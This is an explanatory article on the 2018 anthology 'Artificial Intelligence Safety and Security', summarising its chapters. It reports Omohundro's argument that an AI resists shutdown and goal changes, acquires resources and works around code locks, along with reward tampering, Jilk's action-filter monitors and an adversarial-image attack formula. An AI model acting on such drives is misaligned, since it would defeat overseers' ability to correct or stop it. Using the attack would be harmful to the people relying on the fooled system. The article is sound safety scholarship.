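# Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security (2018), the anthology edited by Roman Yampolskiy

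## What is the book, and how was it put together?

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* is an anthology of 28 chapters about keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm and protecting it from people who would attack or misuse it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, edited the book, and Chapman & Hall/CRC Press published it in the summer of 2018. Seventeen chapters were new, and the other eleven reprint texts from 2000 to 2017, including several well-known early warnings about machines that outsmart people.

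Catalogues give different dates for the book. The British bookseller Hive dates the hardback to 19 July 2018, and the Swedish chain Akademibokhandeln dates the paperback to 23 August. Some library records, such as WorldCat's, give 2019. These are all the same book. Routledge, the publisher's current storefront, still sells it as a first edition with a 2018 copyright.

The publisher aimed the book at professionals. A German trade listing gives the target audience as "Professional Practice & Development", and a copy of the publisher's 2018 listing classifies the book as a reference work. In the description on WorldCat, the publisher contrasts the book's technical, computer-science approach with competing titles that take a philosophical view and address general readers. This slightly overstates how technical the book is, since the publisher says elsewhere that the chapters range from "broad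 interest opinion essays" to "highly formalized algorithmic approaches". The publisher also says the chapters can be read in any order.

### Safety, security and control

People often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, but *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

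They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number and checks that the two match. This works against noise but fails against Eve, an adversary who rewrites the message, because Eve can compute a new checksum for her forgery. To detect the forgery, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. She wants the message to arrive intact in both cases, but she needs a different tool against Eve because Eve, unlike noise, adapts to her defences.

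The same goes for AI systems. A self-driving car that behaves well in ordinary traffic may still be open to hackers, and a medical system that leaks no data may still give biased advice. A security breach can also cause a safety failure, as when someone hijacks the car and it crashes.

The anthology covers both safety and security. It has one chapter on vulnerabilities in a widely used robotics framework, two on adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them), and many more on what goals a powerful machine should have. Yampolskiy also had his own reason for combining the two subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he and Spellchecker describe AI safety as partly an adversarial field, like cryptography, in which the opponent may be the machine itself. This makes it harder to separate safety from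 security by whether people intend the harm. If a machine gets around its own safeguards, the case looks like one of safety because its makers did not intend the harm, but the defenders face something much more like an attacker than random error.

The terms *superintelligence* and *control problem* also recur throughout the book. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, a usage that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The control problem is the problem of keeping such a system from acting against human interests. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collected more than thirty definitions of this and related problems, then defined it himself as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He sorts the proposed solutions into two groups, those that limit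 what the machine can do, for instance with a restricted environment or an off switch, and those that shape its goals.

*Value alignment*, which means making an AI's goals or choices agree with human values, belongs with the attempts to shape what the machine wants. Yampolskiy quotes a formal version by a researcher named Worley. Let U_H(x) be the value a human places on an outcome x, and U_A(x) the value an AI places on it. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of outcomes if, for every pair x and y in the set,

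U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, whenever the human likes y at least as much as x, so does the machine. One gap in this definition is that an AI indifferent between all outcomes passes, because it always likes y at least as much as x. Another is that humans must have a consistent ranking of outcomes, and Worley himself doubted that humanity has one. He ended up with two looser conditions: the AI must learn the human's values, and the human must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them.

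### The two parts and their authors

Yampolskiy put the reprinted texts into Part I, "Concerns of Luminaries", and the new chapters into Part II, "Responses of Scholars". According to Michaël Trazzi's *Book Review: AI Safety and Security* (2018), a chapter-by-chapter account on the forum LessWrong, Part I runs in chronological order. It opens with chapters by Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil. Later chapters are by the physicist Max Tegmark, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist David Brin and the American diplomat Matt Chessen. Bostrom wrote two chapters, one of them with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of what he called "friendly AI". Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio wrote the only chapter in this part that reports experiments on machine-learning systems of the day.

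Part II shares no authors with Part I but is just as mixed. Its contributors include the mathematicians Edward Frenkel and Olle Häggström, the economist James Miller, the political scientists Mahendra Prasad and Maurizio Tinnirello, philosophers, a team of roboticists and a seven-person group writing on machine learning.

The contents list has 46 different chapter authors, 13 in Part I and 33 in Part II, counting Bostrom and David Jilk once each although both appear twice. J. Beidler, a reviewer whom Routledge quotes, also gives 46 contributors. Häggström (2018), in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, gives 47, which is the total if Yampolskiy is included for his introduction.

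Some of the chapters written for the book were discussed or shared before it came out. Häggström recalls that Miller, Kaj Sotala and Phil Torres discussed theirs in detail in September and October 2017, at a guest programme on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) that he and Anders Sandberg organised in Gothenburg. While the book was still forthcoming, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies announced a preprint of another chapter, which its managing director, Steven Umbrello, co-wrote.

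### The preface and the list of failures

Yampolskiy's preface, "Introduction to AI Safety and Security", recounts the history of AI with a focus on its failures and on how people might have prevented them, in Beidler's description. The 2016 paper by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker can stand in for it. Its subject is the same, and the publisher's blurb for the anthology opens with two sentences, about the Golem of Prague and military robots, that come almost word for word from the paper's last paragraph. (The co-author, one "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.)

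The core of the paper is a timeline of sixteen failures between 1959 and 2016. In 1982, software designed to make discoveries found a way to cheat instead. In 1983, an early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. In 2016, a Twitter chatbot became abusive. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker included only failures of a system's intended intelligence, listed only the first case of each kind, and excluded failures caused by hacking. The list therefore contains only safety failures under the 2025 definitions.

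They distinguish mistakes in learning from mistakes in performance. In a learning mistake, a system learns something that only correlates with what its designers wanted. In one often-told story, a vision system meant to recognise tanks had instead learned to tell the photographs' backgrounds apart. Badly chosen rewards cause similar trouble. For example, a program rewarded for possessing a football touched the ball over and over.

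The timeline doesn't support the exponential trend that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see in it. Ten of the sixteen cases date from 2015 or 2016, and there are none between 1983 and 2010. The acknowledgements thank Yampolskiy's Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and a list that people put together from recent news in 2016 will lean heavily towards 2016. When Yampolskiy published a longer version, *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), on the site Mind Matters, he added four cases, none of them later than 2016. Failures may still have been rising fast, since far more AI was in use.

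Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise from these cases that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They also propose what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, which holds that every security system eventually fails. With ordinary software this is tolerable, because someone loses money or privacy and the engineers try again. With a superintelligence, a single failure could be beyond repair, so the safeguards would have to work every time.

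The theorem's weakness is the word "eventually". No observation could count against it, because any system that has not failed yet might still fail later. It also gives no rate of failure, so a safeguard that fails once in ten thousand years satisfies it as well as one that fails next week. The asymmetry between recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes does not depend on the theorem. If people cannot recover from a mistake, engineers cannot rely on their usual method of releasing a product, watching it break and fixing it.

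### Was it the first?

The publisher's description calls the anthology "the first edited volume" on the challenges of constructing safe and secure advanced machine intelligence. Two years earlier, the same publisher had released *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which Müller (2016) calls the first edited volume on the risks of AI at the start of his editorial. That earlier collection grew out of a conference and a journal issue whose papers drew some 20,000 downloads in their first year, after which the publishers proposed a book.

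Müller's book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, covers solutions as well as risks, so the 2018 claim can't be defended by saying that only Yampolskiy's book was about solutions. Müller introduces five of the eleven chapters after his editorial as dealing with proposals for safer and more ethical general AI, including one by Ben Goertzel on a design meant to keep its benevolent goals as it learns. In another chapter, Steve Omohundro calls for mathematical proofs that systems are safe. Omohundro and Sotala wrote for both books, and Müller's also has a chapter by Yampolskiy.

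There were other precedents. Müller's reference list includes a paper on friendly AI that Yudkowsky published in a 2012 edited collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, so Müller's own claim to a "first" looks doubtful too. In May 2017 Springer published *The Technological Singularity*, a volume on the risks of runaway AI progress and possible responses, edited by Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong.

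The remaining part of the blurb's claim depends on the word "secure". No chapter in Müller's book appears to deal mainly with outsiders attacking an AI system. Yampolskiy's chapter there has "security" in its title, but it is about stopping a machine from finding shortcuts to satisfy its own goals. The 2018 anthology may well have been the first to combine research on hacked robots and fooled image classifiers with research on superintelligence, though that is a narrower distinction than the one in the blurb.

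### The editor

The combination of safety and security reflects Yampolskiy's own career. He told UofL News (2024), his university's news service, that he came to AI safety through online poker. His doctoral research, which he finished in 2008, was on security for poker sites, and he wrote algorithms to detect the automated players that were a nuisance there. He then realised that the bots would keep improving. He founded a cybersecurity laboratory at Louisville, and his faculty page lists AI safety, digital forensics and behavioural biometrics (identifying people by how they act) among his interests.

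In October 2011, Yampolskiy presented a paper called *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach* at a conference in Thessaloniki. UofL News credits him with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are a bit more careful. They date the phrase to 2010, allow that someone may have used it informally before, and note that an engineering journal printed "Safe AI" in a title in 1995. They claim only that he popularized "AI safety" and was, to the best of their knowledge, the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication.

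In his later work, Yampolskiy argues that the problem has no solution. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled and that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), published in the same Chapman & Hall/CRC series as the anthology, has chapters on unpredictability, unverifiability and uncontrollability.

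This seems inconsistent with the book's stated purpose of helping to develop safe and secure AI. Yampolskiy was already pessimistic two years before the book came out, when he and Spellchecker wrote in their 2016 paper that the steps towards friendly AI are "simply impossible". They argued that human values are too inconsistent and changeable to program in, and that nobody could verify that a self-modifying system would keep them. They added that people have human values and still lie, steal and kill, so even a machine that had learned those values perfectly might be dangerous.

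Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of pessimism in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length in 2020. Calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy accepts the challenge and says he will argue for impossibility in the strict sense, with proofs where he can. His case is strong if only a guarantee counts as safety, because nobody has one for any complicated system. But if cutting the chance of catastrophe from, say, one in five to one in fifty is worth a career, most of the anthology's authors were doing sensible work. Yampolskiy rejects risk reduction as a standard where extinction is possible. In the 2024 interview, he said nobody should develop general superintelligence until someone can prove that a safety mechanism scales to any level of intelligence.

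## What do the eleven reprinted texts argue?

The anthology's first chapter is *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay in which Joy (2000) urged scientists to give up some lines of research. Yampolskiy made a similar call in 2024, to hold off on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. The second chapter is Kurzweil's reply to Joy, from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

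### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up research

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. All three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb, he wrote, goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so a small group might be able to cause destruction that once only states could. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030.

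Joy took a slower danger just as seriously. He found it in a passage that Kurzweil quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people hand decisions to machines one at a time because the machines decide better. Eventually, without any machine rebelling, society becomes too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

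Joy disliked the idea of building defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world, but Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world itself. That left what he called relinquishment. His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) later reinforced. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and inspectors would have to look into private laboratories and computer networks. The precedent is also weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

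In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, a 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) said that organisers kept pairing him, as the optimist, with Joy, as the pessimist, and that he always ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were feasible. They disagreed about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, for example on machines that can replicate in the wild. He argued that broad bans would cause deaths by holding back medicine, push research underground and keep responsible people from developing defences.

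As evidence, he cited computer viruses, which had spread for years through a largely unregulated industry while programmers' improvised defences kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers. On the risk that a defensive shield could harm the people who built it, he pointed out that nobody would choose to live without an immune system just because autoimmune diseases exist. He also liked a safeguard called the broadcast architecture, in which each self-copying machine has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure server, so that operators can cut them off.

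Kurzweil said that none of this carries over to AI. The broadcast architecture works only on machines that are not intelligent enough to get around it, and he considered intelligence "inherently impossible to control". He hoped instead that AI would grow out of human society and absorb its values, and he conceded that this was vague. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, objected that this hope leaves open whose values the machines would absorb. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, wrote that an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also be used for offence, which is close to what Joy had said about shields.

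### Omohundro's chess robot

Unlike Joy and Kurzweil, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explains in detail why a machine with a harmless purpose would do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. He called the tendencies "drives", but his argument does not require a machine to feel anything. When he presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

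He defines an intelligent system broadly, as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. A game-playing robot of this kind has a strong reason to improve its own software, because a faster algorithm helps in every later game. If engineers lock it out of its own code, the lock becomes another problem for it to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

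Self-improvement carries a risk for the robot, since a careless edit might change its goal for good. It therefore has reason to state the goal explicitly, as a utility function U that gives each outcome a number. Omohundro relies here on a theorem from economics. If an agent's choices are free of certain inconsistencies, it behaves as if it were choosing the action a with the highest expected utility,

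EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P(o | a) is the agent's probability for outcome o if it takes action a. Inconsistency is costly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Rivals can exploit such flaws, and Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove them before any rival did.

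The drives follow from this. The robot judges every proposed change by its current utility function. A version of itself that preferred checkers would play less chess, so it resists the change. It also resists being switched off, because it would then play no chess at all. Energy, matter and computing power help with almost any goal, and a goal about chess includes no concern for whom the robot hurts in getting them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, the robot wants money for chess books and tutors, and it may scatter copies of itself so that losing one matters less. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are therefore instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with its final goal.

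Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might, for instance, rewrite its utility function to value revenge if showing the change to a rival would deter an attack. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds some stranger exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro also discussed wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success. A robot whose goal is to raise a stored count of games won can edit the count, but doing so would gain nothing for a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

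A more serious difficulty is that the theorem doesn't limit what a utility function can be about. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the anthology on his blog in December 2018, noticed that many discussions of AI risk assume goals that reach far across time and space. His counterexample was Google Translate, whose goal concerned only the next sentence it would produce. Such a system can be perfectly consistent and still have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. McCluskey thought Omohundro had taken wide-ranging goals for granted, but was nearly certain that people would someday build AIs to which Omohundro's warnings apply. That seems right, because anyone who wants a machine to run a long project needs one that takes the future into account.

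McCluskey also mentions that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disputes Omohundro's assumption that an agent will defend whatever goals it has, including slightly wrong ones. Christiano thinks an AI that wants its makers to stay in control would help them find and fix its flaws.

A 2018 post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, raised another objection to Omohundro's argument, that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space of options it searches. This is true of an ordinary chess program, which considers only positions on a board. But Omohundro assumes his robot has a model of the wider world, so the objection mostly shows how far the robot was from the AI of the day.

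Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, accepted the drives but questioned whether they lead to war with humanity. Suppose an AI would win a conflict with probability p. It has reason to fight only if

p · U(win) + (1 − p) · U(lose) > U(cooperate).

An AI that doubts it would win a conflict with people has less reason to fight, and people can reduce that reason further by making cooperation more valuable to it. This argument offers little reassurance about an AI that is sure it would win.

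The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the general thesis with decision theory. He imagined picking an agent's desires at random and asked which choices it would tend to make. Such agents tended to favour choices that left less to chance, preserved their desires and gave them more options later. He found no similar general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. This seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal leads an agent to seek resources. However, nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. Developers want systems that accomplish large tasks, and such goals are more likely than most to make resources useful.

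In his own chapter, from 2015, Drexler looks for a way to use superintelligent problem-solving without creating an agent like Omohundro's. One idea is to have AI systems compress the ability to learn and improve into the shortest possible program, since a very short program has little room for facts about the world that it could use against people. Researchers could then experiment on capable systems and use them to work on safety. McCluskey called the chapter "frustratingly cryptic" but probably the most important in the book. He thought the approach worth trying even if it had only a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI, because it carried so little risk. It would give researchers time to find a lasting solution.

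### Giving a machine the right goals

If a capable machine will defend its goals, the goals it starts with matter a great deal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) treat the problem as an ethical one in a survey for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with ordinary software, such as a mortgage-screening program that turns out to discriminate by race, and say such systems should be predictable and open to inspection. They then move to machines as intelligent as people, whose designers cannot check every action in advance. They also consider what people might owe to machines, and argue that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one is made of silicon.

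Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considers how to build human values into a machine in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016). Writing them directly into a program seems hopeless to him, because a machine will follow an incomplete instruction literally, with disastrous results, like the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice." He proposes that the machine learn values from examples instead. People label a set of outcomes by how good each one is. The machine learns a rule that fits the labels, applies it to new outcomes, and acts to bring about the ones that score well.

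The examples will always be ambiguous in some way. If every good outcome in the set shows healthy, smiling people, the data cannot show whether the health or the smiles made it good, and a machine might fill the world with smiling dummies. Soares wants the system to detect when its examples fit two possible rules and ask its operators which one they meant.

His other, less obvious problem arises when a machine's model of the world changes. Suppose engineers build a machine to make diamond and define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. At first, atoms are the basic objects in the machine's model. It then learns more physics and switches to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which nothing is labeled "carbon". A chemist knows that carbon is whatever has six protons in its nucleus, but the machine needs a rule for carrying the old definition over to the new model. Without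 one, its goal may refer to the wrong thing, or to nothing.

Tegmark had raised a physicist's version of this worry in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge* (2014). He imagines an AI that is programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven and then concludes that souls do not exist. McCluskey found this scenario unlikely but thought human values complex enough that any attempt to encode them risks something similar. Carbon has an exact counterpart in the new physics, which the machine only has to find, but a soul may have none, and then somebody has to decide what the goal should have been. Tegmark also argues that if everything is an arrangement of particles, a fully precise goal has to specify which arrangements are better than others. He doubts that humans will be part of the future unless people can work out that ranking rigorously.

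Soares's method also depends on what the machine learns from the labels. It might learn what earns a good label rather than what makes an outcome good, and then pursue the label itself, much as Omohundro's robot could edit its count of wins.

### Photographs that fool a classifier

The problems Soares described were still largely hypothetical when he wrote. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed a failure in a system that already worked well. Researchers knew that tiny changes to an image file could make a classifier mislabel it, but an attacker who can edit the file already has access to the system. Kurakin and colleagues asked whether the altered images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed.

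Their simplest attack changes every pixel of an image X by the same small amount:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y)).

Here J(X, y) measures how badly the classifier does on image X when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇_X J shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The attack moves every pixel in that direction by the same amount, ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each change is small, but all of them push the classifier towards a mistake. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel out.

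They attacked Inception v3, a leading image classifier of the time that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. They printed ordinary and altered images, photographed the pages with a phone, and used software to crop the pictures and feed them to the classifier. With ε at 16, the classifier correctly labeled about 80% of the photographed ordinary images and about 36% of the altered ones. It had also labeled about 36% of the altered images correctly before they were printed, so printing and photographing them barely weakened the attack.

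Subtler attacks survived less well. One method that adjusts the image in many small steps cut accuracy to about 1% on the original files, but the classifier got about 60% of the images right after they had been printed and photographed. Photography blurs the fine detail this method depends on, so a physical attacker had to accept cruder and more visible changes. The researchers also knew the classifier's inner workings when they computed the attacks, which a real attacker might not. A survey of attacks in Part II discusses the difference between attacks made with and without this knowledge. Training on altered images has since become a standard defence, though it protects best against the kinds of attack used in the training.

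### Brin's robot children

Brin's essay, from 2016, is much less technical. He surveys several ways AI might arrive, including one in which families take in childlike robots and raise them at home. The idea is appealing because people have long experience of teaching selfish children to behave well, and a slow childhood would give them time to notice problems. Like Kurzweil, Brin hopes here that machines will pick up values by living among people. But evolution has prepared children's brains for that kind of upbringing, and a robot's designers would have to supply the equivalent. A company could also make a million copies of one successfully raised robot, including any flaw its family had missed.

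### Machine propaganda

Chessen's 2017 report dealt with nearer dangers. He predicted that within ten years people would be unable to tell whether they were dealing with a human online, and that most online speech would be machines talking to machines. Governments and other groups would use these systems to tailor propaganda to each person, and human speakers could not keep up. His remedies included privacy laws and Americans paying for news again. McCluskey doubted that paying for news would help, since advertising had funded American television news in the 1960s, when it was fairly responsible. He blamed sensationalism on growing competition for attention. He thought disinformation by itself fell far short of an extinction risk, but might make important governments short-sighted just when they had to deal with more permanent dangers.

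### Openness and the race

In the last reprinted text, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers whether AI developers should share their work. He thinks that in the short and medium term, openness mostly speeds up progress and spreads its benefits. Companies would still do research without exclusive rights to the results, because they need skilled staff to use other people's discoveries and because being first puts them some months ahead.

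Bostrom worries most about the final stage before machines surpass people. If one developer is far ahead, it can slow down to work on safety without losing its place. Openness narrows the gap between leaders and followers, and in a close race each developer has a reason to skip precautions. Openness also makes a singleton less likely to emerge, that is, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, which could in principle end the race. Much depends on what the last obstacle is. If it is a missing idea and computers are already fast enough, publishing that idea could let small groups build dangerous systems. If it is computing power, the large laboratories keep their advantage anyway. Bostrom is much more favourable to sharing safety research, since outsiders can hardly help make a system safe if they know nothing about it.

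Some developers now publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. These open models trail the best closed ones, and by Bostrom's reasoning a closed laboratory could pause for safety work for roughly the length of that lag before they caught up. The pause could be longer if the laboratory has a stronger unreleased model, or if its followers learn from its products and so slow down when it pauses.

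## What do the seventeen new chapters argue?

Bostrom's essay on openness ends Part I. The seventeen chapters after it are new in that Yampolskiy did not take them from earlier books or magazines, but some of their arguments were already public. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) set out the full argument of Jilk's chapter two years earlier. Sotala (2016) had already blogged about four of the scenarios that his chapter develops, under the title *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*.

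### Proving that an agent is safe

David Jilk objects to words like "guarantee" and "prove" in writing about the safety of general AI. His main result is that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will always behave well.

Jilk adapts his model of an agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action y_k, which its program chooses based on everything that has happened so far, and then receives a perception x_k from its surroundings. A *history* is the record of these actions and perceptions, y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₙxₙ. A *deontology*, a word Jilk borrows from ethics, is a set G of histories that count as good. He assumes that some histories are bad, and that an agent with a good history always has a good next action available. Verifying an agent means showing that after every good history it picks an action that keeps the history in G.

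It follows that some possible agents always behave well and others don't. (As Jilk writes the condition, the good action may depend on a perception that arrives only afterwards, but the proof needs an action that is good whatever comes next.) Jilk then applies Rice's theorem (1953): if a property concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property.

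Suppose a program could check whether any agent always behaves well. For any program M, we could write software for a household robot that behaves perfectly while running M in the background, one step per cycle, but breaks a window if M ever finishes. The robot always behaves well exactly when M runs forever, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

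Jilk calls his theorem "unsurprising", and it doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. His example is an agent that never does anything, which is easy to verify. He expected proofs about more interesting agents to be very laborious, because programmers would need a new proof after each change to the code, and a proof about a learning system would have to cover everything it might perceive.

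Engineers do verify microprocessor designs, an example Jilk takes from Yudkowsky. This doesn't conflict with Jilk's theorem, because the engineers need a proof for only one particular design and can change the design if the proof fails. The work is arduous even with automated tools and a specification that stays fairly stable once detailed design begins. Jilk expected the specification of a general AI to keep changing, because nobody had built one before.

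Such proofs also don't solve Jilk's other problem, which is that people care about what happens in the world, while a proof about software covers only its outputs. He points out that verifying a microprocessor does not ensure that people will use it only to build good AI. Even a rule like "never kill a human" is hard to write down. Engineers could list the ways of killing, but the list would never be complete, and an agent that gained from somebody's death would find a way that wasn't listed. If they instead forbade the agent to cause a death, they would have to define "cause". Working out the consequences of motor commands takes a model of physics and human behaviour that nobody has.

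Jilk considers a partial remedy, a small separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks the bad ones. Engineers would have to verify only this filter, which could stay the same while the agent learned. But if the agent proposes to build a successor, the filter has to judge whether another arbitrary agent will behave well, which no procedure can do in general. Making every successor carry the same filter might help, but it would restrict what the successors can be.

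Jilk concludes that "to a significant extent we will simply have to take our chances", though he thinks careful design can improve the odds. Yampolskiy draws nearly the opposite lesson from impossibility results, since he wants nobody to build a superintelligence without a proof of safety. Jilk's theorem shows that one kind of guarantee is unavailable, which people can take as a reason either to stop asking for guarantees or not to build the machine.

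### Attacks on classifiers and robots

Two chapters deal with human attackers. Kuznetsov and colleagues survey adversarial examples and sort the attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because a patient attacker can train a substitute model and use it to develop the attack. An attacker may therefore not need the inside knowledge that Kurakin and colleagues used.

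Portugal and colleagues examine the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework that has no security by default and sends messages between components in clear text. They add encryption and access controls. In his review, McCluskey noted that they seemed more concerned with how much these measures slow a robot down than with how well they secure it, and guessed that the researchers had only routine risks in mind.

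### Measuring how far preferences are from ethics

Under Worley's definition of value alignment, a machine fails if it reverses the human's ranking of even one pair of outcomes. Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable instead count the reversed pairs, and use the count to compare a person's preferences with a set of ethical principles. *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, a companion paper by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), gives the mathematics.

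A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a list of preferences in which one choice can depend on another. Suppose a car buyer prefers convertibles to hardtops, and wants a convertible to be red but a hardtop to be blue. These three preferences are enough to rank all four possible cars. Suppose also that safety guideline A differs from the buyer's ranking only by placing red hardtops above blue ones, because red is easier to see. Safety guideline B keeps the buyer's colour preferences but ranks hardtops above convertibles, because a fixed roof protects passengers.

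| Rank | Buyer | Guideline A | Guideline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red convertible | red convertible | blue hardtop |
| 2 | blue convertible | blue convertible | red hardtop |
| 3 | blue hardtop | red hardtop | red convertible |
| 4 | red hardtop | blue hardtop | blue convertible |

Four cars make six pairs. Guideline A reverses one of them, so its distance from the buyer is 1/6, or about 0.17. Guideline B reverses all four pairs of a convertible and a hardtop, so its distance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

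Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, explain how a machine would use this number. If the distance is below a threshold, the machine follows the person's preferences. With a threshold of 0.25, it would buy the red convertible under guideline A. Under guideline B the distance is too large, so the machine would go down the buyer's list until it reached a car within a second threshold of what the guideline recommends. If the second threshold is strict, the machine would skip both convertibles and suggest the blue hardtop.

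Real choices have more features, and the number of pairs of options grows very fast. With m yes-or-no features there are 2^(m−1) · (2^m − 1) pairs, which is 130,816 for nine features. Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compare two such networks exactly. Their shortcut, which estimates the distance from the preference statements, takes 27 milliseconds. It disagreed with the exact method about 9% of the time on which of two networks was closer to a third. They tested it on randomly generated networks because they had no real data. In a related paper, *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, experiments showed that following the principles did not make decisions much worse by the person's own preferences.

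The number of reversed pairs is a poor measure of how serious a disagreement is. If the buyer's preferences differed from a guideline only on whether working brakes matter in one rare kind of car, the distance could be as small as in the dispute over red paint. Designers would have to account for seriousness separately, for example by ruling out some options altogether.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a broader criticism from philosophers that AI researchers tend to treat people's preferences as their values. The criticism applies only partly to Loreggia and colleagues, because they keep ethics in a separate network. But they still represent ethics as a ranking of outcomes, the same way they represent a taste in cars, and somebody has to write that ranking.

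### Whose values, and which ethics?

Mahendra Prasad's chapter asks whose values should count and how to measure them. He draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision. One of his suggestions is to add some chance to the voting, so that people gain less from misreporting what they want. McCluskey thought a superintelligence would have better evidence of people's wishes than their votes and would rarely need an election. That assumes people would accept a machine's estimate of what they want, but one purpose of voting is to let people decide without having to accept such an estimate.

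Steven Umbrello and Angelo De Bellis recommend value-sensitive design, in which designers ask early on whom a technology will affect and what those people value, and keep revising their answers. Mark Walker argues for judging actions in AI safety by their consequences rather than by fixed rules. He also expects people to develop weapons that could destroy humanity before they develop defences against them, which would mean Kurzweil is wrong to trust defensive technology.

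### Shaping what a machine wants

Seth Herd, Stephen Read, Randall O'Reilly and Jilk consider how a machine's goals might change as it learns. They see trade-offs between preventing this drift, keeping the machine from tampering with its own rewards, and running it efficiently. McCluskey worried less about drift, because he expected an AI that started with roughly the right goals to become better at protecting them. But an AI that can't recognise which of its goals are slightly wrong would protect those too, as follows from Omohundro's argument.

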